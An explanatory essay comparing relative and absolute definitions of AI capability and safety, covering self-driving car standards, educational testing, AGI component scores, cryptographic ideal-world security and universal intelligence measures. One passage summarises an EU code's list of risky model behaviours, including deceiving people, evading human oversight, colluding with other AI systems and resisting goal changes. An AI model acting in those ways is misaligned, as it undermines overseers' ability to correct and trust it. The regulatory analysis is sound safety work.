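# Relative and absolute definitions of AI capability and safety

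## Two ways to define what an AI system can do and how safe it is

There are two ways to define how capable or how safe an AI system is. An absolute definition lists things the system must do, or sets a level it must reach, without referring to any other system. A relative definition compares the system with something else: a person, an earlier model, a way of acting that people already trust, or the world as it would have been without the system.

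A driver's safety can be judged in both ways. An examiner passes a learner who carries out every manoeuvre on a list, such as pulling out at a junction, reversing into a space and stopping in an emergency. An insurer wants to know whether the driver has more crashes than the average driver. Both are judging whether the person drives safely, but they can reach opposite answers. A learner can perform every manoeuvre perfectly in the test and then crash often because they read messages at the wheel, while someone who hasn't crashed in thirty years may be unable to park. The insurer's answer also depends on how other people drive. If everyone else gets bad enough, a bad driver becomes better than average without improving.

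An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone uses or prompts it well, which may be much more than it does for a careless user. A safety property is a condition on what the system does or causes, such as a limit on the chance of serious harm. Some definitions of capabilities and safety properties refer to a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A driver's habits amount to a policy in this sense, and so does a language model, since it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

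An absolute definition can be a list of requirements or a fixed level on some measured quantity. A driving examiner's sheet is a list. Its items don't trade off against each other, so excellent parking can't make up for running a red light. But the sheet doesn't test anything its writer left out, such as driving at night. A fixed level might be no more than one injury crash per million miles. Every injury crash counts, whatever caused it, so nobody has to foresee the particular mistakes. But somebody has to choose the number and then collect enough miles to tell whether a driver meets it.

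European railway law allows a list, a fixed level or a comparison. Under the regulation that the European Commission (2013) adopted for assessing railway risks, a company could show that a hazard was acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing its system with a similar one already running, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The independent assessor could not dictate which method the company used. For explicit estimates, where a technical failure could lead directly to catastrophe, the company did not have to reduce the risk further once the failure rate was at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous running. The company could replace this fixed limit with a comparison, using a higher failure rate in a particular country if it showed that the country's existing level of railway safety would be maintained.

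### What a comparison has to fix

"Better than a human driver" lacks five things it needs to be a definition. The British government has encountered most of these gaps while writing a safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

The most obvious gap is the reference, the driver with whom the vehicle is compared. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on how to put the standard into practice, describes how this driver was chosen. The official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had proposed three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on anything more specific. The average driver is a fairly low bar, even if it sounds neutral, because the average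 includes people who are drunk or distracted. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver, and section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

Then there is the relation in which the system must stand to the reference. Let $s_A(t)$ be the score of system $A$ on task $t$, let $s_R(t)$ be the reference's score, and let $w(t)$ be the weight of the task, with all the weights adding up to one. The system is at least as good *on average* if

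$$\sum_t w(t)\,s_A(t) \;\ge\; \sum_t w(t)\,s_R(t).$$

An AI system $A$ *dominates* the reference $R$ if $s_A(t) \ge s_R(t)$ for every task $t$ in the range, in which case the weights on the tasks no longer matter. It is *indistinguishable* from the reference if a judge who sees only their behavior cannot tell them apart better than by guessing. Indistinguishability is an odd safety requirement because a system can fail it by being too good. For example, a judge could tell a self-driving car from a human driver because the car never drifts in its lane.

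A comparison also covers only some tasks. The operator Waymo has published research on 56.7 million miles that its vehicles drove in the United States up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. They had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The Department for Transport takes these results as a sign that current vehicles do better than an average driver, but adds that results may differ for other firms and on British roads. Under one of its ten draft principles, anyone who argues for a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

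The judgment also depends on who makes it and what they know. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public tended to describe careful driving by what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards, and much less by crash statistics. A statistician would use the crashes but has to wait for them to happen, and the department notes that collision figures come too late for an official who must decide now whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The choice of judge matters even more when the task is to predict or advise, because the judge may know less than either of the parties whose answers are being compared.

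A relative definition also specifies what each side may use. For example, a driver is harder to beat in a new car with automatic braking than in an old one. With AI systems, the usual questions are how much time, money and computing power each side may use, and whether the person may look things up.

The standard set by a relative definition can change over time. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, from a 2022–2024 baseline. If it meets that target partly because people drive better, "as safe as the average driver" will be a much harder standard in 2035 than in 2026, even though the wording is the same.

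### How the choice of relation changes the verdict

The relation is probably the easiest of the five to overlook. This invented example illustrates how much it can matter. Each score is the percentage of situations that a driver handles without error.

| Task | Share of all situations | Automated car | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway cruising | 50% | 99 | 95 |
| Town traffic | 30% | 96 | 92 |
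| Parking | 15% | 98 | 85 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 5% | 80 | 95 |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **97.0** | **92.6** |

The car does clearly better on average, but it does not dominate, because it does worse in the pedestrian row, where people are most likely to die. The average is weighted by frequency, so those situations make up only a twentieth of the total weight.

Suppose someone counts harm instead, and decides that one error with a pedestrian is as bad as $k$ errors elsewhere. Per hundred situations, the car then causes $2 + k$ units of harm and the careful driver causes $7.15 + 0.25k$. The car looks better if $k$ is below about 7. If $k$ is 20 and both drive exactly as before, the car causes 22 units of harm and the driver 12.15, which makes the car nearly twice as dangerous.

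Absolute definitions have the same problem. If the standard is an overall average of at least 95, the car passes and the driver fails. If it is at least 90 on every row, both fail, the car on pedestrians and the driver on parking. If it is at least 80 on every row, both pass.

Dominance removes the argument about weights, but it is very demanding. A system that is far better at 999 tasks and slightly worse at one does not dominate the other. Measurement error makes dominance even harder to show. If someone tests two equally good systems on a hundred tasks, each will seem to do worse on about half of them by chance. Anyone testing for dominance therefore has to decide how large a loss counts and how finely to divide up the tasks. These decisions require some of the judgement that dominance seemed to avoid.

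RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has raised the worry about averages for real vehicles. It told the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The department's draft partly addresses this by saying that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. This requires more than a good average but less than dominance. On the evidence so far, Waymo's vehicles do not resemble the invented car. The company claims that they have 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and 82% fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists, so its figures show an improvement for each of these groups as well as on average.

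The department eventually proposed draft principles that turn the comparison into a list of behaviours, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. It considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the near future, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The department believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, taken together, be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that a list of behaviours can't establish. The annual crash monitoring that the Act also requires could establish it once there are enough vehicles on the road.

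### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

People who design school tests have argued about the same choice for much longer. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "percentile", ranked people by their place in a distribution. According to *The History of Educational Measurement* (2026), Galton called this scaling "relative" and saw that it had no objective reference point. To partly remedy this, he described the performance to expect at particular percentiles. These descriptions were early anchors, fixed cases that give a scale of differences an absolute meaning. He also thought that relative standing was often what mattered in practice. He wrote that blurred sight would be invaluable to one man in a nation of the blind, though it would hardly earn him a living anywhere else.

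The modern terms come from the American psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each one's score with those of earlier trainees, the "norm group". This norm-referenced reading suited the air force, which had a limited number of places and wanted the best applicants. By the late 1950s Glaser was working on programmed instruction, in which teachers revised their materials until almost every student learned the lesson. When nearly everyone scores close to full marks, a teacher learns almost nothing from ranking them. In 1963 Glaser proposed a criterion-referenced reading, which compares a score with a clearly described skill or body of knowledge.

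The education researcher James Popham describes a school that teaches 250 hard words and then tests pupils on a sample of them in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a review of the idea after fifty years. On a criterion-referenced reading, a pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list. On a norm-referenced reading, the same pupil might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the norm group did. Popham grants that the percentile is useful for deciding which pupils most need extra help, but thinks it is no use for deciding what to teach next.

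One confusion that Popham describes also arises with AI. People call a test norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, but these terms describe the conclusions drawn from its scores. The same scores can support both kinds of conclusion. For example, a model might solve 90% of the problems on a mathematics test and also do better than most of the students who took it, but neither result implies the other.

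The other confusion is over the word "criterion", which Glaser used for both a domain of knowledge and a level of performance. This is close to the difference between a list and a fixed level. By the end of the 1970s most specialists had settled on the domain, because they thought a teacher could use a description of the content but not a pass mark alone. They seem to have been right at least that the level depends on the domain, since a score of 90% means nothing until someone has specified what the test covers. Whoever sets the pass mark at 90% has also quite possibly looked at what pupils of that age usually achieve, in which case the absolute standard is partly based on a comparison.

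Describing the domain is also hard. American schools once had hundreds of narrow objectives, more than any teacher could use. They later adopted descriptions so broad that Popham thought they would only confuse teachers.

### Why AI makes the choice pressing

A teacher can list the words a student should be able to spell, but nobody knows how to write such a list for much of what people want from AI. In *The Steering Problem* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that we can state clearly what it means to predict well but not what it means to be as useful as possible, so he used a well-motivated person as the standard for comparison. "Safe" is similarly hard to define, and it is also hard to check whether a system meets a fixed level of safety. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the total risk from a model is difficult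 to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data to learn from. AI companies increasingly look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some stated baseline.

People and earlier models are readily available for comparison. A developer can give the same task to a new model, an old model and a professional, and a judge can often pick the best answer without being able to write down what makes an answer good. This explains much of the appeal of relative definitions in AI.

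An easily obtained reference can still be a poor one. The European Commission allowed a railway company to rely on a reference system only if that system had already proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The reference system also had to have similar functions and interfaces to the new one, and run under similar operating and environmental conditions. Whether the old system was acceptably safe is an absolute judgement, and the comparison depends on it, because matching a system that was never acceptable shows very little. These conditions will often be hard to meet with earlier AI models. Most have been in use only briefly, and people will give a more capable successor work they would not have given the model it replaced.

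## Definitions that list components

A list can define a capability if someone knows what belongs on it. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that is about as broadly capable as a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides these abilities into ten components and counts a system as AGI when it scores 100% on all of them.

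### Ten components of general intelligence

The components come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built it over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at recalling stories are usually also good at recalling lists of words, but no better than others at judging musical pitch, a psychologist infers that both memory tests draw on the same ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom.

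*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces Hendrycks and colleagues' list of machine abilities to a standard table of 16 broad human abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They kept vision and hearing, and they split long-term memory, which the table treats as one ability, into two components.

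| Component (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, society, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
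| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

"A Definition of AGI" splits each component's ten points among narrower abilities. Reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. The test for adaptation is a card-sorting game whose rule the player must infer from feedback. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation.

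"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten components equally to reward breadth, and grants that other weights could be reasonable. This choice seems fairly harmless. If long-term memory had been one component, with storage and retrieval counting half each, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

The list describes tasks and gives sample questions, but it is not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't reach 100% just by training on the published examples. Two graders may give the same model different scores, a drawback the authors accept.

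Both scores are old by the standards of the field, but as of August 2026 the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The nearest thing to an update is a forecast by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition. In October 2025, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a later posting of the essay, he said he was more confident in the forecast after seeing newer models.

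### Two profiles with the same average

As Hendrycks and colleagues warn, the total leaves out a lot of information. Suppose two AI office assistants, Steady and Forgetful, both average 90 out of 100. Steady scores 90 on every component, while Forgetful scores 100 on nine components and 0 on long-term memory storage. Forgetful is the better assistant on Monday, but by Tuesday it has forgotten its colleagues' names, its manager's corrections and the project it was working on. By Friday Steady, though slightly imperfect, has a week's experience that Forgetful lacks.

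Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets strength in one component make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a number $p$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the result zero. With $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as $p$ decreases without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati takes the mean of $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value.

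| Way of combining the scores | Steady | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 90 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 90 | 36 |
| Geometric mean | 90 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 90 | 0 |

The results for the real models are similar to Forgetful's. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average (the total in an early copy of the paper) but 24% on Fourati's combined measure, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%. From the same test results, a reader of the ordinary average would say GPT-5 was over halfway to AGI, while a reader of Fourati's measure would say it was about a quarter of the way.

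The stricter measures also change which improvements look important. If a developer raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 and changed nothing else, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

Some of this precision is illusory. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, even though one of the model's component scores is zero, because the formula replaces zeros with a tiny constant. A constant of 0.01 points gives roughly 24%, a constant of a millionth of a point gives about 10%, and a true zero gives 0. The result also depends on how finely the list is divided. When Fourati applies the unweighted geometric mean inside the reasoning component, GPT-5's 70% becomes 5% because the model scores zero on the one-point card game. With enough subdivisions, almost any system would have a zero somewhere.

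Fourati offers outside evidence that 24% is closer to the truth. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. I don't think this is a natural yardstick, because similar percentages on unrelated scales are weak evidence, especially with only two models to compare.

A deeper problem is that some gaps matter much more than others. A profoundly deaf professor would score zero on auditory processing, and therefore at most 90 on the ordinary average and zero on the geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. A gap in memory storage matters more because so much other work depends on it, and a formula that treats all ten components alike can't reflect this.

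All these measures give 100 when every component is at 100. Fourati therefore agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about which systems would be AGI, and disagrees only about how far other systems are from it. The professor is a problem for both definitions, and so is the argument in *a bad definition of agi*, a reply on the forum LessWrong. The reply distinguishes the claim that some AGIs will score 100% from the claim that all of them will, and rejects the second because a system might use its strengths to get around a weakness.

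Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for a missing ability "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a long record of earlier work each time, which takes a lot of computation and breaks down once weeks of material have accumulated. They are right to look past the workaround when identifying which part is missing, but a workaround that reliably gets the job done should count when assessing what the system can do if someone uses it well.

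### The adult behind the list

The definition sets the levels for its ten components by reference to a person. General knowledge, for instance, means roughly what most well-educated people know or have come across. A score of 100% means doing at least as well as that person on every component, which is a dominance requirement. The definition looks absolute because the reference is built into the questions, so a grader can go through the components without having a person to compare with.

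In the paper, a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, not merely someone with a college degree. The examples cover calculus, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the pose of ancient Greek statues, and many graduates would probably fail some part of the test. The examples are in English, and the paper acknowledges that they are not culturally neutral.

This hidden comparison is common. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined a selection of prominent AGI definitions and found that every one that set a threshold measured AI against humans. The paper introduces a framework, DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: a workable test, a breadth requirement, a clear role for autonomy, a precise standard of comparison, and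 a rule that stays stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may change it and who profits from the verdict.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that the AI systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on those systems |
|---|---|
| Beating people on chosen tasks | Yes, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
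| Doing most paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on scales of depth and breadth | "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI |
| Matching an adult on every broad ability | No |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No |

The first and fourth rows can both use the phrase "well-educated adult", but they set different tests. Beating the adult on many tasks is much easier than matching the adult on all ten components. The claim sounds convincing because its wording suggests the harder test, although it is based on the easier one.

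These verdicts depend on one author's selection and scoring, and some of the evidence is out of date because newer models have done better. The "no" for learning was based on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, in the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the test cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

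Better models haven't ended the disagreement. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. More test results won't settle this, because Agüera y Arcas looks for generality and Bach for efficient learning.

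### What a list is good for

Even people who reject the total can use the ten separate scores to find out what a model lacks, which they couldn't learn from a bare statement that it is worse than an educated adult. Khoja and Hiscott considered what it would take to fix each of GPT-5's shortfalls. They thought ordinary engineering would probably deal with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts. They expected memory storage to need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, because developers freeze a model's parameters after training.

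A list also makes disagreements easier to trace. Two graders who arrive at 55% and 62% can compare their sheets and find the items they scored differently. And the standard doesn't depend on how well other models or people perform. GPT-5 would still score 57% if every rival model improved, and the mathematics component would be just as hard if graduates became worse at calculus.

The lowest score does not always show where a system's deficit lies. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual reasoning test on which leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get a written description of the puzzle instead of the picture. The lost points are counted under reasoning, but the fault seems to lie largely in vision. Human ability categories also may not transfer to machines. Factor analysis found abilities that go together in humans, and Aguilera Briones notes that a test that measures a human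 ability well may measure something else in an AI system. Strong scores do not guarantee usefulness either, since in some trials they did not lead to practical help for users.

### Lists in safety rules

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 1.3 of its safety and security chapter lists model features that could lead to large-scale harm. The list has 14 capabilities, including offensive hacking, deceiving people, evading human oversight and automating AI research. It also has 10 propensities, or tendencies in how a model behaves, such as inventing facts, colluding with other AI systems or resisting attempts to change its goals.

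The Code's appendix overlaps with the list by Hendrycks and colleagues but serves the opposite purpose. Its 14 capabilities include learning new tasks, because a model that keeps learning after release may acquire abilities that nobody tested. GPT-5's score of zero in this area holds it back from being AGI, but is mildly reassuring to a safety assessor.

The drafters declared both lists non-exhaustive, so a company that has examined all 24 items in the appendix still has to ask what else could go wrong. This seems right for a technology whose dangers are partly unknown, but it means that the appendix is a guide to where to look, not a definition of a safe model. It also doesn't specify how much hacking ability is too much. Companies set their own risk levels, and another part of the Code lets them rely on comparison with a similar model already judged safe.

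The listed items can also be comparative. One propensity, "lawlessness", includes disregard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, so an assessor applying it has to imagine that person.

### From a list of requirements to an ideal party

Cryptographers have had longer to find out what goes wrong with definitions that list components. They study how people who don't trust one another can compute something together from private information. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the bidders want to know who bid most without revealing their bids beforehand. *Privacy* (nobody learns more than the result) and *correctness* (the result is right) seem like obvious requirements.

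Suppose Anna encrypts her bid for a painting and sends it to the auctioneer. Her rival Ben intercepts the message and can't read it. But some encryption schemes, such as the one Pascal Paillier published in 1999, let anyone add numbers while they are still encrypted. If $E(m)$ is an encryption of the number $m$, then

$$E(m)\cdot E(1) = E(m+1),$$

with multiplication in a suitable number system. Ben multiplies Anna's message by an encryption of 1 and submits the product as his own bid. When the auctioneer opens the bids, Anna has offered €7,200 and Ben €7,201. Ben never read Anna's bid before the opening, and the highest bid won, so the auction satisfied both requirements. It was still worthless.

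The obvious repair is to add *independence of inputs*, which means that a cheat must not be able to choose a bid that depends on someone else's. But Yehuda Lindell, who wrote *How to Simulate It* (2017), a widely used tutorial on security proofs, has given two reasons not to define security by such a list. The first is that the list may still omit a requirement, especially since different applications need different ones. The second is that a definition should be simple enough for people to see that it rules out every attack, including ones nobody has thought of.

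Cryptographers therefore turned to defining security by comparison with an ideal. Ran Canetti gave this approach an influential formulation in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (2000), drawing on work from the 1980s and 1990s. In an imagined ideal world, everyone privately hands their input to a perfectly trustworthy party, who computes the result and announces it. In the real world there is no such party, so people exchange messages according to a protocol. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in the real world that an attacker couldn't achieve in the ideal one.

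More exactly, for every efficient attacker $A$ on the real protocol $\pi$, there must be an efficient attacker $S$ in the ideal world, called a simulator, such that for all inputs $x$

$$\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A}(x) \approx \mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S}(x).$$

Here $f$ is the task the trusted party carries out. Each side of the formula is the joint output of the honest participants and the attacker, and $\approx$ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage.

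The auction protocol fails this definition because of Ben's trick, even though the definition never mentions independence. Suppose Anna's bid is a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the trusted party announces the winner and the price. In the ideal world, Ben must submit his bid without any information about Anna's, so he has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of bidding exactly one euro more, but in the real auction he does so every time. Anyone who compares the outcomes can tell the two worlds apart, so no simulator exists and the protocol is insecure. The same comparison also rules out protocols that leak bids or announce the wrong winner.

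Canetti also proved that, under suitable conditions, a large protocol designed as if a trusted party performed some step remains secure when a secure protocol replaces that party. Meeting a list of separate requirements does not guarantee this in general, because parts that each satisfy the list may be insecure when combined.

The comparison is seriously limited because whatever the ideal party permits counts as secure. If two colleagues ask the ideal party for the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the answer. A protocol that reveals both salaries is therefore perfectly secure by the definition, since the ideal party would have revealed them too. If someone instructs the ideal party to publish every losing bid, an auction that publishes them is also secure. Someone still has to decide what the ideal party may disclose, and a list of requirements is useful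 again for that decision.

Cryptographers sometimes have to weaken the ideal. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that when two people toss a coin by exchanging messages, no protocol can fully prevent one of them from gaining an advantage by quitting early. No protocol could therefore match a fully fair ideal party. For two-party protocols, cryptographers commonly use a weaker ideal party, who gives the cheat the result first and then lets the cheat decide whether the honest person gets it too. Under this definition, a protocol can count as secure even if the cheat can get the result and keep it from the honest person.

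## Reference points inside general measures of intelligence and agency

A general formula might avoid using an educated adult as the reference point, as a list of components does when setting its levels. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. IQ compares a person with a larger group. Legg and Hutter thought an absolute measure would be more meaningful for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would keep changing as technology improved.

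They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the agent should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

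The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$ because a short program can print zeros in a loop, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to specify. It scores lower than a crude learner that usually repeats whatever brought reward before.

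Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, because this preference helps an agent only if the environments it meets tend to be simple, which the weights assume.

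The formula doesn't mention any other agent, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. $K$ is defined relative to a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, enough to make the new machine imitate the old one. Those bits matter little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but here $K$ is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

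Even three bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a melody-guessing game.

| | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Melody | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.114 and agent B 0.038 on reference machine 1, but A scores 0.027 and B 0.103 on reference machine 2. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

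### How to make doing nothing look brilliant

The effect can be arbitrarily large. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that the right choice of machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on a single chosen environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out the consequences for the measure in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

In one possible environment with two buttons, an agent that presses the left button first gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent that presses the right button first gets nothing forever. The definition requires every computable environment to have some weight, but it doesn't limit how much of the total weight one environment can have. Leike and Hutter gave 99.9% of the weight to an environment like this. On a scale from 0 to 1, every agent that presses left first then scores above 0.999 and every agent that presses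 right first scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Anyone who knows an agent's first move can therefore give it a score near the top or bottom of the scale by choosing which button to reward.

This applies even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. If the test uses a different one, AIXI can score almost zero while other agents score almost one. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine for which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

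A bad choice of machine does much less damage when the task is only to predict. A forecaster sees the right answer after each guess, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of mistakes, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version of AIXI that starts out almost sure that any departure from a particular policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as that policy gives tolerable rewards, the agent never departs from it, so it never discovers that its assumption was wrong.

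No agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second. The weights would be irrelevant if one agent dominated another, but since none does, there is no ranking without them.

### Whether some machines are more natural

The obvious defence is that nobody would choose, in good faith, a machine on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But it is hard to define what makes a machine natural, and several attempts have failed or only moved the problem elsewhere.

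Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by having universal machines imitate one another at random, with short imitation programs more likely than long ones. The natural machines would be those that come up most often in the long run, but the process has no stable long-run distribution. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This requires choosing the standard machine, and the test might not exclude the dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary machine with about 10 extra bits if the agent abandons its policy only when expected reward falls below 0.001. In the other direction, the length of the imitation program depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short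 description.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests, more modestly, that people may find it easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine, since choosing a machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who originated this approach to prediction, found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought the choice should reflect what the observer already knows.

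*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) partly solves this problem by giving every environment the same weight as a mirror image in which high rewards become low and low rewards become high. An agent that acts at random then scores one half. Whatever an agent gains in the two-button environment by always pressing left, it loses in the mirror image, so an agent that does nothing also scores one half and can no longer be rated highly intelligent. This gives the scale a fixed reference point, but the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards still depends on the weighting, since someone could put most of the weight on one environment and its mirror image.

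The defence from naturalness probably works for large differences. Under any sensible choice of machine, Deep Blue would not score higher than an agent that learns quickly in thousands of settings. The defence helps much less when comparing two capable agents with different strengths, which is when people are most likely to want a measurement.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a Turing machine. It measures how hard a process has pushed the world towards what it prefers by how unlikely such a good result would otherwise be. For an outcome $x$,

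$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

If 1 in 1,024 equally likely possibilities is at least as good as the outcome, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

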